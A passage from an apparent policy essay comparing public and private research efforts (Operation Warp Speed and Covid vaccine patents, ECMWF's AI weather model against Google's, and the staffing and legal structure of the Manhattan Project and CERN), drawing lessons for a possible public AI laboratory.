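In May 2020 the US health and defence departments set up Operation Warp Speed to speed up the companies' work. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first by January 2021. Its scientific head was Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK. He took a salary of one dollar and worked as a contractor, which let him keep his GSK shares; the ethics rules for federal employees could have prevented that. A general took charge of logistics.

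The programme backed six vaccines based on three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used mRNA, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used viral vectors, and Novavax and Sanofi-GSK used proteins. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes this mix as a way to reduce risk.

Backing several types of vaccine made it more likely that at least one would work. If each of the six vaccines had a 30% chance of success and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. If vaccines of the same type always succeeded or failed together, the three types would give only three independent chances, and the figure would fall to 66%. With six vaccines of a single type, it would be 30%. In reality, even the chances of different types were not fully independent, because all six vaccines targeted the spike protein.

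Companies normally wait for trial results before they build up production. Under Warp Speed they made doses during the trials, and the government took on much of the risk that those doses would be wasted. The trials still had to enrol enough people and wait for enough infections. By January 2021, all of the six vaccines except Sanofi and GSK's were in large-scale production, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

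The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require firms to fill its suppliers' orders for scarce materials first. Pfizer took no development money and at first did not have this help. In December 2020 the company agreed to sell the government another 100 million doses, and the government agreed to help it get supplies.

Warp Speed missed its target for doses but produced vaccines very quickly. Pfizer and Moderna had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, but administering them was also a problem. In mid-January the states had received about 31 million doses and given people only 12 million. Of the six vaccines, US regulators authorised three by the end of February 2021 and Novavax's in 2022, but never AstraZeneca's or Sanofi and GSK's.

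Building early also led to waste. The government paid Emergent BioSolutions to reserve production lines in Baltimore, where workers contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. Congressional investigators later found that the company's poor quality control had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses.

### What a guaranteed order is worth

Suppose a company must spend $500 million on trials and $200 million on making 100 million doses before it knows whether its vaccine works. It puts the chance of success at 50%. If the vaccine works, there is an even chance that the company sells every dose at $19.50 and an even chance that rivals reach the market first and it sells only 10 million. The US first agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose, and the production cost of $2 a dose is in the range that Lalani and colleagues cite for mRNA vaccines. The other numbers are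 invented.

The table shows the company's profit or loss in millions of dollars, first without government help, then with a guaranteed order for all 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine works. In the last column the government also pays for the trials.

| What happens | Chance | No help | Order | Order and trial costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine fails | 50% | −700 | −700 | −200 |
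| It works and demand is high | 25% | +1,250 | +1,250 | +1,750 |
| It works but rivals take most of the market | 25% | −505 | +1,250 | +1,750 |
| Average | | −164 | +275 | +775 |

The order turns the company's average loss into an average profit. It lowers the chance of success the company needs to break even from 65% to 36%, but does not make the vaccine more likely to work. Taxpayers take on the risk of low demand and may end up with 90 million unneeded doses.

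Even with the order, a company would still lose $700 million if its vaccine failed. Pfizer could survive that loss, but a small company might not be able to raise that much money in the first place. That is a good reason to pay a company like Moderna during development, as NASA did with its milestone contracts.

### Pfizer's order

In July 2020 the US government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, to be paid once regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer's executives have often said that the company took no US government money to develop the vaccine, which is true of direct payments. Pfizer's example shows that a rich company can pay for a huge trial itself and still finish ahead of a government-funded competitor. Pfizer had signed its agreement with BioNTech four months before the order, so the order cannot explain why Pfizer started work on the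 vaccine.

Pfizer could reasonably expect governments to buy a working vaccine in a pandemic, and it had the US order five days before its final trial began. BioNTech received $445 million from the German government for development and production. The vaccine also used the publicly funded spike design and Karikó and Weissman's method. Pfizer's success is therefore weak evidence that companies could have made the vaccine without governments, but better evidence that a government need not manage or finance every stage.

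### Vaccines from state laboratories and firms

Russia was the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine for general use, approving Sputnik V on 11 August 2020. The Gamaleya centre, a laboratory under the health ministry, had tested it on only 76 people. China had authorised limited emergency use of a killed-virus vaccine from Sinopharm, a state-owned company, in July. Cuba's state laboratories were slower, and the country authorised their protein vaccine, Abdala, in July 2021.

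The table compares these with the three Western vaccines. The dose counts are approximate, especially for the state producers.

| Vaccine | First authorisation | Final trial results by then? | Efficacy in final trial | Doses supplied by end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | July 2020, limited use | No | 78% | Over 1 billion |
| Sputnik V | August 2020 | No | 92% | Low hundreds of millions |
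| Pfizer-BioNTech | December 2020 | Yes | 95% | 2.6 billion |
| Moderna | December 2020 | Yes | 94% | 0.8 billion |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | December 2020 | Yes | 70% | 2.5 billion |
| Abdala | July 2021 | Yes | 92% | Tens of millions |

The state producers got their vaccines authorised first, but Pfizer and BioNTech were the first to present convincing evidence, when they announced their initial results on 9 November 2020. Two days later, Sputnik's backers announced 92% efficacy based on only 20 infections.

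The efficacy figures are only roughly comparable, because the trials took place in different countries and with different variants of the virus. Sinopharm's participants were mostly young men, so its trial provided little evidence of how well the vaccine protected older people. *The Lancet* published Sputnik's results in February 2021, but outside scientists found inconsistencies in the data and could not obtain the full data. The World Health Organization (WHO) approved Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use in May 2021. It has never approved Sputnik V or Abdala.

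Sputnik's main problem was production. Its two doses use different viruses, and the second was hard to mass-produce. Russia signed contracts for far more than it could supply, and buyers such as Argentina waited months for second doses. Gamaleya developed a promising vaccine quickly but, unlike Oxford, had no partner that could manufacture on AstraZeneca's scale.

Sinopharm, which is state-owned, already had factories and used a method that Chinese manufacturers knew well. Sinovac, a private Chinese company, used the same method and supplied a similar number of doses, so state ownership does not explain Sinopharm's output. Both companies relied on older technology, and China did not authorise an mRNA vaccine of its own until 2023.

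Cuba's result may be the most impressive relative to the country's size of about 11 million people. After decades of investment in state biotechnology, and while under US sanctions, Cuba developed its own vaccines, gave them to most of its population and exported some. However, it had few other ways to get vaccines, and its laboratories did not have to compete with foreign companies for scientists the way an American agency would.

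### Companies that failed

Private companies failed too, including some of the most experienced. Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021 because they produced weaker immune responses than natural infection. It then agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Sanofi and GSK had to repeat an early trial after a weak response in older people, and their vaccine came too late for most of the emergency.

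CureVac, a German mRNA company, started before Moderna or BioNTech. The US Department of Defense funded its work on a rabies vaccine, which in 2013 became the first mRNA vaccine of its kind to be tested in humans. Germany bought a 23% stake in CureVac for €300 million in 2020. But the company's Covid-19 vaccine was only 48% effective, and CureVac withdrew it in October 2021. Many scientists think the vaccine worked poorly because it used unmodified mRNA, although new variants may have contributed.

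Publicly funded university projects also failed. Australia dropped the University of Queensland's vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positive results in HIV tests. Judging companies only by Pfizer and Moderna, or state laboratories only by Cuba, would make them seem far more reliable than they were.

### Who invented Moderna's vaccine?

NIH and Moderna had worked so closely that they later disagreed about who had invented what. NIH said that three of its scientists, Kizzmekia Corbett, Barney Graham and John Mascola, had helped invent the mRNA sequence. Moderna told the US patent office that they had not, according to FDAnews' *Moderna and NIH Dig in Over COVID-19 Vaccine Patent Dispute*. Francis Collins, who had led the Human Genome Project and by then ran NIH, said that Moderna had made "a serious mistake".

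The dispute affected licensing as well as credit. In the United States, each owner of a patent can license it without asking the others, so as a co-owner NIH could have let other companies use the sequence. Moderna offered to share ownership, according to CBS News' *Moderna offers NIH co-ownership of COVID vaccine patent amid dispute with government*, but did not accept that the NIH scientists were inventors. In December 2021 it put the patent aside to allow more time for talks, while filing a further application that preserved its claims, according to Moderna's *Statement on Intellectual Property* (2021). Neither side appears to have announced an agreement on who the inventors were since then.

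The government held separate patents on the spike design and was paid for it. Moderna took a licence in December 2022 and made a $400 million catch-up payment, Fierce Pharma reported. BioNTech later agreed to pay NIH $791.5 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech inks settlements with NIH, Penn in COVID-19 vaccine royalty disputes*, and the German broadcaster DW reported a further $467 million for the University of Pennsylvania. Moderna's and BioNTech's payments for the spike design total nearly $1.2 billion, more than three times the direct pre-pandemic US investment counted by Lalani and colleagues. That is only about 1% of the $100 billion that BMJ Group (2023) says Pfizer and Moderna had earned from Covid-19 vaccines by March 2023.

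These payments did not give the government control over prices. It paid Moderna $15.25 a dose in its first order and $26.36 in 2022. Pfizer then planned to charge American insurers $110 to $130, and Moderna followed. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) argues that the government should have attached conditions to its money earlier. The government had the most bargaining power in 2020, when Moderna needed funding, but it was also in a hurry.

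A separate lawsuit over Moderna's vaccine could leave taxpayers paying part of any compensation. Two companies, Arbutus and Genevant, said Moderna had used their patented fat droplets. Moderna answered that it had been working for the government, so a law from the First World War required the patent owners to claim compensation from the government instead. A judge accepted this for only about 6.2 million doses, which had gone to government employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026).

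In March 2026 Moderna agreed to pay the two companies $950 million and to appeal. According to Moderna (2026), it will owe them up to $1.3 billion more if it loses the appeal and nothing further if it wins. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* reports that one judge at the hearing in November repeatedly asked why the vaccine work had not been "for the government". Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke University, told Bloomberg Law that companies might avoid government contracts if they remain exposed to such claims.

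### The cancellations of 2025

The US government launched Warp Speed under Donald Trump, whose second administration cancelled much of the research that could have followed from it. In May 2025 it ended a $590 million award that the previous administration had made in January for Moderna's bird flu vaccine. In August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, arguing that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections. In the opinion piece *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad puts the cancelled funding for these projects at nearly $500 million, more than Lalani and colleagues' figure for direct US investment in the 35 years before the pandemic.

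Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute, which had provided most of the directly related NIH grants, were also ordered to remove references to biodefense and pandemic preparedness from its website, CIDRAP reports in *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) warn in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that greater scrutiny of such grants could threaten decades of progress.

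Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine survived because it could attract paying customers. In early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to review it, according to Alvarado (2026) in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*. The agency had approved it by August, but Pecci (2026) reports in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna’s potential blockbuster flu* that distrust of mRNA could limit its sales.

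Moderna had a harder time replacing its bird flu funding, because governments are almost the only customers for a vaccine against a pandemic that may never come. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund financed by governments and charities, offered up to $54.3 million towards the final trial, less than a tenth of the cancelled award.

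## Europe's public weather centre against company AI forecasts

Governments pay for most of the world's weather observations, and for decades no company could match the best public global forecast, which came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In 2022 and 2023, Huawei and Google presented AI models, trained on data the centre had given away, that beat its main model on most standard tests. ECMWF then built its own AI model and by 2026 was close behind Google. ECMWF trained its first competitive AI model on 64 chips in about a week, whereas the Human Genome Project had needed a large increase in spending to catch up with Celera.

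### How the centre came to lead

European governments founded ECMWF in 1975 to pool scientists and computers that few national weather services could afford alone. About 35 countries now support it, and the full members pay in proportion to their national income. Its budget is on the order of £100 million a year, including payments from the European Union for climate and air-quality services. In 2022 it moved its forecasts to a new supercomputer in Bologna with about a million processor cores, under a four-year contract worth over €80 million. The centre specialises in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead and leaves public warnings to the national services.

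A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into small cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each one changes. ECMWF's model has cells about 9 kilometres wide in 137 layers and moves forward 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. Before the first step, the centre has to estimate the weather in every cell, including those with no instruments. It does this by adjusting its previous short forecast to fit the latest readings from satellites, aircraft and weather stations. Forecasters call the result an analysis. Small mistakes in the analysis grow from day to day, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting points, to estimate how likely each outcome is.

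Better analyses, the estimates of the atmosphere's state from which forecasts start, explain much of the centre's lead. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 2024 from weather services and research institutes around the world. When each physics-based model started from its own institution's analysis, ECMWF's model was the most accurate. When they all started from ECMWF's analysis, the other models improved, and the German weather service's model became as accurate as ECMWF's on the main test, temperature in the middle of the atmosphere.

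### Forecasts from past weather

An AI weather model is a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, without using equations for the atmosphere. It then uses its prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 steps.

Training such a network requires a record of past weather without the gaps that instruments leave. The usual one is ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather back to 1940. ECMWF made it by combining old observations with a fixed version of its physics-based model. The European Union paid for it, and anyone may use it for free. Companies used ERA5 to train Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast, their best-known weather models of the early 2020s, much as Celera drew on the public genome data.

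How developers measure error affects what a network learns. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, bringing winds of 30 metres per second to one and leaving the other calm. A model that predicts the storm in A has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 30² + 30² = 1,800 if it is wrong, or 900 on average. A model that predicts winds of 15 metres per second in both towns always has a squared error of 15² + 15² = 450. Training on squared error therefore favours the second forecast, although it is certain to be wrong. This is why the first AI models blurred the weather more the further ahead they forecast.

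Newer models train on versions of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a set of forecasts together. The score is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual weather, minus half the average distance between the forecasts. Lower is better. In town A, two forecasts of 15 score 15 − 0 = 15, while one forecast of 30 and one of 0 score 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, so the network does better by showing both possible outcomes than by averaging them.

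### The challenge from Huawei and Google

Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast appeared as preprints in late 2022 and in leading journals in 2023. Huawei reported that Pangu's five-day forecasts of pressure patterns for 2018 had about 11% less error than those from ECMWF's physics-based model. In Google's comparison, GraphCast beat the same model on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a weather variable, a height and a lead time. In December 2024 Google published GenCast, which produces an ensemble of forecasts and beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. These percentages measure how often a model did better but not by how much, and results on related targets tend to be similar.

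Some early tests also gave the AI models an advantage they would not have in daily forecasting, because the tests started them from ERA5, which is not available until days after the event. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore distinguishes between AI models started from ERA5 and those started from ECMWF's daily analysis. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) warns that measuring accuracy against ERA5 probably exaggerates the AI models' advantage. It still found AI models ahead on record heat, where a network that learns from the past might be expected to fail.

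ECMWF's scientists accepted that the companies' forecasts had overtaken theirs on many standard scores. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the centre's own AI model, also reported that a network could produce a forecast within minutes on one GPU, while a physics-based model needed about a thousand ordinary processors.

Google has since replaced GraphCast and GenCast with its WeatherNext models. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, which produces a new forecast every hour instead of every six. For weather near the ground, its grid is as fine as that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and the model takes in satellite images directly. But it still learns from ERA5 and needs ECMWF's analyses to start each forecast.

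### The centre's own AI model

Two ECMWF scientists, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer, published exploratory work on AI forecasting in 2018. In October 2023, ten months after the GraphCast preprint, the centre began running an experimental model called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Its design drew on GraphCast and on a similar network that Ryan Keisler had published in 2022. The AIFS paper has 16 authors, including the centre's director-general at the time, and Google's paper on WeatherNext 3 has 25. Author lists are only a rough guide to team size, but neither project seems to have needed hundreds of specialists.

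In tests on 2022 weather, AIFS had errors around 10% lower than the physics-based model's through most of the lower atmosphere. At longer range, it could forecast more than 12 hours further ahead with the same accuracy, so its seven-day forecast was about as good as the physics-based model's forecast for six and a half days. AIFS did worse in the stratosphere and underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones.

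AIFS became an official product, with round-the-clock support, on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). An ensemble of 51 AI forecasts followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). Lang, Alexe and colleagues had trained the research version of this ensemble in about seven days on 128 GPUs (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024). ECMWF reported gains of up to 25% over its physics-based ensemble, but again worse results high in the atmosphere. The AI model runs about ten times faster than the physics-based model and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026).

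The centre kept its physics-based model, which it needs to make the analyses and which predicts many things that AIFS does not. In May 2026 it upgraded both models. The new physics-based model produced slightly different analyses, so the centre had to train the AI model on them too. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* acknowledges that some scores fell, mostly in the Arctic, but argues that keeping the old AI model would have been worse. Google also had to adapt, and trained WeatherNext 3 partly on trial data from the centre's new system.

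### How the models compared in 2026

Rasp and colleagues compared Google's WeatherNext 3 with the new AIFS ensemble in daily use from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Google's model was about 10% more accurate for temperature, wind and humidity above the ground in the first week of the forecast. The researchers equate a 5% gain with about six hours of extra warning, so 10% would give roughly half a day. That is a substantial lead, since forecasts used to improve by about a day per decade. But Google ran the test, it lasted only six weeks, and the two models did not have exactly the same reference data. Against the previous WeatherNext model, AIFS was about level on temperature, slightly worse on wind and better on rain.

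Hurricanes provide a more independent test. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) checked the 2025 forecasts for the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). In the Atlantic, Google's model predicted storm tracks slightly better than NHC forecasters up to three days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model ranked in the middle over that period but was close to Google's at four and five days.

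The NHC's report does not rank AIFS. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, shows that AIFS too beat the official forecast on tracks across the Atlantic and Pacific, but was no better than a simple statistical baseline on wind strength. ERA5 is too coarse to show a hurricane's core and tends to make storms too weak. Google had added a separate database of past storms to its training data, and ECMWF could have used that database too.

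Google's model outperformed the NHC again in 2026. By early September, its track errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures left out both of ECMWF's models. In August, ECMWF introduced a wind strength correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in a test on the 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to ECMWF's single forecast, not its ensemble.

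The evidence on ordinary weather is more favourable to the centre. *AIFS ENS and ECM ENS Remain Top North America Medium-range Forecast Models* (March 2026), by the private consultancy Climate Impact Company, ranked ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles first for North American temperatures six to ten days ahead. The ranking covered only the previous 30 days, and the Google model the consultancy found competitive was GraphCast, which was old by then.

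The centre is also ahead of other public bodies. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that the AI models of the US, Canadian and Japanese weather services were about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based model, and that AIFS was more accurate still. China's model had the lowest errors after day seven, but only because it blurred its forecasts heavily. Several of the paper's authors work at ECMWF, and no company entered a model.

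### Why a public body could catch up

The most obvious explanation is that the models take little computing power to train. The table shows the number of chips multiplied by the hours each model took to train. Because the chips differ in speed, only large differences between these figures are meaningful.

| Model | Developer | Chips and time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 192 for about 16 days, four times | 295,000 |
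| GraphCast | Google | 32 for about 4 weeks | 21,500 |
| GenCast | Google | 32 for 5 days | 3,800 |
| AIFS | ECMWF | 64 for about a week | 10,800 |
| AIFS ensemble, research version | ECMWF | 128 for about a week | 21,500 |
| WeatherNext 3 | Google | 13.7 chip-years | 120,000 |

At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the AIFS ensemble would have cost about $65,000 to train. This estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and, above all, the decades of observations and supercomputing behind ERA5, which ECMWF's members had already paid for. A frontier AI model trained with 10^26 operations needs roughly 2,600 times as many GPU-hours. Because training was so cheap, the centre could compete without asking governments for a new budget. But other weather services could afford the same computing time, so low cost does not explain why the centre did better than they did.

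Open methods mattered at least as much. Huawei and Google published how their models worked and, as *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) shows, also released the trained networks. ECMWF could run GraphCast every day alongside its own model and see where each did better. The US, Canadian and Japanese services went further and adopted GraphCast's design. This let them catch up with the best physics-based model, which is good evidence that published methods and free data can get a competent public agency most of the way to matching the companies' forecasts.

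ECMWF also contributed its own methods, describing an ensemble trained with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in December 2024, six months before Google published the similar method behind WeatherNext 2 and 3. An earlier Google model had already used a score of this kind, so neither organisation can take full credit for the idea.

Control of the data is a weaker explanation, because ECMWF gave its rivals the same record it used, ERA5. Rasp and colleagues credit ERA5 with much of the rapid progress in AI forecasting. Withholding it might have delayed Google, but would also have held back the weather services of ECMWF's own members. Producing ERA5 did give the centre's staff long experience with the data's flaws, and no company could cut off the centre's supply. Germany's weather service trained on its own reconstruction instead, and its forecasts got worse faster than the others.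 McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues blame the training method, however, so this does not show that ERA5 was essential.

The centre's existing users helped AIFS spread more than they helped it improve. National weather services already received ECMWF's forecasts several times a day, so the centre did not have to find customers. A growing number of its members also build their own AI models with its shared software, Anemoi. But forecasters will switch to a rival's model when it is better. The National Weather Service (2026), the NHC's parent agency, reports that the NHC tested Google's model and began using it as guidance within one season.

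ECMWF's experience suggests that catching up cheaply can work as a public strategy, at least where a latecomer can train a model for the price of a car and check its forecasts against the next day's weather. Companies took the early risk of testing whether AI forecasting worked, and the centre then produced a first version of its own model in less than a year. The strategy brought the centre close to Google but not ahead of it, and it would work less well if Google stopped publishing its methods.

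The centre is now also trying approaches that it cannot simply copy. In November 2026 it began introducing a model for real-time use that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). On 4 December, Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

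## The Manhattan Project and CERN, which had no private rival

Unlike Europe's weather centre, which had to catch up with Google, the Manhattan Project and CERN never faced a company pursuing the same goal. Both attracted outstanding scientists, but largely by means that a public AI laboratory would not have.

### What the bomb cost

President Franklin D. Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942, and the project tested one in July 1945. The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for Congress (Stine, 2009). In its most expensive year, it took 0.4% of US economic output and 1% of federal spending. Today, 0.4% of output would be about $125 billion.

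An early estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost was $148 million. The final bill was about 15 times as high, although it covers two more years. Nobody knew which way of making the explosive material would work in time, so the Army paid for two at once, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and making plutonium at Hanford in Washington state. Few members of Congress could object to the overrun, because hardly any knew about the project. In February 1944 congressional leaders in effect agreed to give the War Department whatever money it asked for.

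The government was also the only customer a company could have had for an atomic bomb. Stine contrasts the bomb, which only had to work, whatever it cost, with the energy research of the 1970s, which had to lead to products that people would buy.

### How the project found its workers

Contractors employed 120,000 people on the Manhattan Project at its peak, according to the personnel history of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge. Most of them built or operated the plants.

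No private company was racing the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, but many were competing with it for workers. Its Hanford site was remote, and Boeing in Seattle and the Kaiser shipyards in Portland were also hiring. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, had to offer comparable wages. After three months of good attendance, it also paid mechanics a bonus equal to the cost of their journey to the site, and the same amount again after six months.

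The District also had help that no ordinary employer could get. It held the highest priority for labour, so government employment offices sent suitable applicants to its sites before offering them other jobs. When machinists and toolmakers ran short, the War Manpower Commission forced other firms, even those doing urgent war work, to release them. Employers could refuse a certificate of availability to workers who quit while the project still needed them, which in principle kept those workers out of other jobs for 60 days.

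The draft both threatened the project and helped it keep people. *The Draft and the Bomb* (2012), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, explains that the armed forces drafted some 200,000 men a month at the height of the war, and that local boards decided who could stay in civilian work. By law, the boards could not exempt a whole laboratory and had to judge each man separately, but secrecy prevented his employer from telling them what he did.

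Until late 1943 the Manhattan District mostly left its contractors to request draft deferments for their own workers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, personally supported requests for only 31 young scientists and technicians. After the rules tightened that December, the District set up a board of three Army officers to screen requests. In the first months of 1944 it won exceptions for 566 scientists under the age of 22, and between February and August 1945 it certified more than 5,700 deferments. If the Army drafted someone essential anyway, the District could have him assigned to a special unit and sent back to his old job in uniform. By the time the first atomic bomb fell on Japan, the District had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men for military service on the project.

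### How leading physicists recruited one another

The project could get machinists through orders and priorities, but it needed senior physicists to come willingly. *The Manhattan Project*, a government history, describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit them. Robert Bacher agreed to come but promised to resign as soon as the Army put the scientists under military command. Isidor Rabi stayed at the government's radar laboratory in Massachusetts and became a consultant to Los Alamos. Oppenheimer's main competitors for physicists were therefore other war projects, and he could appeal to a widespread fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

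Junior scientists were harder to find. Security rules prevented Los Alamos from sending recruiters to universities, and the laboratory had little housing for new arrivals. It was still short of physicists in 1944, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

Los Alamos based many salaries on what people had earned before. Universities usually paid for ten months' work a year, so the laboratory would pay a professor on $3,000 a total of $3,600 for twelve months. It paid young scientists according to their degrees and how long they had held them. These rules caused resentment, because physicists from industry earned more than those from universities, and skilled technicians, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, sometimes earned more than young scientists with doctorates.

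At the project's other laboratories, university scientists probably received the largest pay rises. The Manhattan District thought some of their demands were excessive, but agreed because it could not succeed without these scientists. They had given up lecture fees, book royalties and academic freedom, and now worked beside better-paid colleagues from industry. Even in wartime, with a patriotic cause and legal limits on pay, the government had to pay scarce experts more than it wanted to.

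These advantages did not last long after the war. Once the labour controls ended, the project's laboratories began to accuse one another of poaching staff. In March 1946, a committee under the physicist Wheeler Loomis recommended higher pay and better conditions. A peacetime AI laboratory would have to recruit in a market more like the one in 1946 than the one in 1943, and it would also compete with companies.

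### DuPont and the other contractors

The Army directed the Manhattan Project, but companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont agreed to build and run the plutonium plants for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. It renounced any patents from the work and did not want to stay in the atomic business after the war. Critics in the 1930s had accused the company of profiteering from explosives in the First World War, and it wanted to avoid a repeat. The government also agreed to protect it against losses from this unfamiliar and dangerous work.

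Other firms received more ordinary fees. Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, operated a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and Union Carbide operated another. Tennessee Eastman brought a complete system for grading jobs and setting pay from its existing factories, including a government explosives plant about 75 miles away. The project could hire several large industrial organisations rather than create one from nothing. At one stage the Manhattan District handled draft cases for 344 contractors and subcontractors.

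DuPont's one-dollar fee is a poor precedent for AI. The company had no atomic business to lose, and its other products kept earning money throughout the war. An AI company that accepted the same terms would hand over its main product and its best chance of future profit.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it illegal for companies to compete. The Act also created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the project's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947. A second Act, in 1954, opened part of the field to private firms.

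| | Under the 1946 Act | Under the 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large reactors | Only the Commission could own them | Companies could own and run them with a licence |
| Nuclear fuel | The government owned all of it | The government still owned it but let companies use it |
| Patents | None for making nuclear fuel or weapons | Allowed, except for weapons |
| Technical information | Secret unless the Commission released it | Easier for companies to obtain, with security clearance |
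| Nuclear weapons | Government only | Government only |

The monopoly still relied on staff employed by private companies. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in September 1946 and also ran a government reactor laboratory in New York state. Westinghouse developed reactors for the Navy. By the time Congress opened the market, both contractors had years of publicly funded experience, and they became the leading American suppliers of nuclear power plants.

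Companies did not start competing as soon as they were permitted to. Electricity companies worried about the cost of a reactor and the damage an accident might cause. The Commission subsidised early plants, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. The first large nuclear power station in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened that year with a government-owned reactor. Congress did not let companies own nuclear fuel until 1964.

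A government could in principle create a similar monopoly in AI, but it would be much harder. In 1946 the US government already owned the plants, and the main commercial use of atomic energy was years away. Today companies own most of the AI chips and sell their models to the public, so a legal monopoly would require the government to close or take over existing businesses.

### CERN's treaty and budget

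CERN gained its position by agreement, without any ban on competitors. Twelve European countries signed its founding convention in 1953, and the convention came into force the following year. Europe was losing physicists to the United States, and no single country in western Europe wanted to pay for an accelerator that could match the American ones.

CERN now has about 25 member states, which together contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Each pays roughly in proportion to its national income, so Germany covers about a fifth of the total and the smallest members well under 1%. This formula saves the members from negotiating each country's share of every new machine, although they still argue about the total.

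CERN's members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 because of the cost, before returning in 1983. But a government that wants to save money has to withdraw from the treaty or persuade the other members to cut CERN's budget, which is harder than removing a line from its own budget.

The convention also forbids CERN to do military work and requires it to publish its results, which helps to explain why no company wants to compete. A collider produces records of particle collisions and, sometimes, evidence of a new particle. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 was important to physics, but nobody could charge for using it. Companies make money from building CERN's magnets, electronics and tunnels, so they have more to gain as suppliers than as rivals.

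### Why physicists come to CERN

CERN has only about 2,700 staff, many of them engineers and technicians who build and run the machines. About 12,000 visiting researchers use its facilities, and their own universities and institutes usually pay them. These institutions also pay for and build much of the equipment that detects and records particle collisions.

CERN can therefore draw on thousands of specialists without bidding for them. They come because of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring that collides protons at higher energies than any other collider. A physicist who wants to study the Higgs boson directly has no better place to work. CERN's competitors have been other public laboratories. Fermilab, near Chicago, had the most powerful collider until the LHC overtook it in 2009. Fermilab shut its collider down two years later, and many of its physicists now work on CERN's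 experiments.

Specialists come to CERN for its collider only because nobody else has one. A public AI laboratory with a large cluster would be one of several places where they could train a big model, and the others could pay them far more.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which the United States tried to build in Texas, was to have a ring 87 kilometres around and nearly three times the LHC's planned collision energy. No company wanted to build such a machine, and the only comparable project was CERN's plan for the smaller LHC. Congress nevertheless cancelled the SSC in October 1993.

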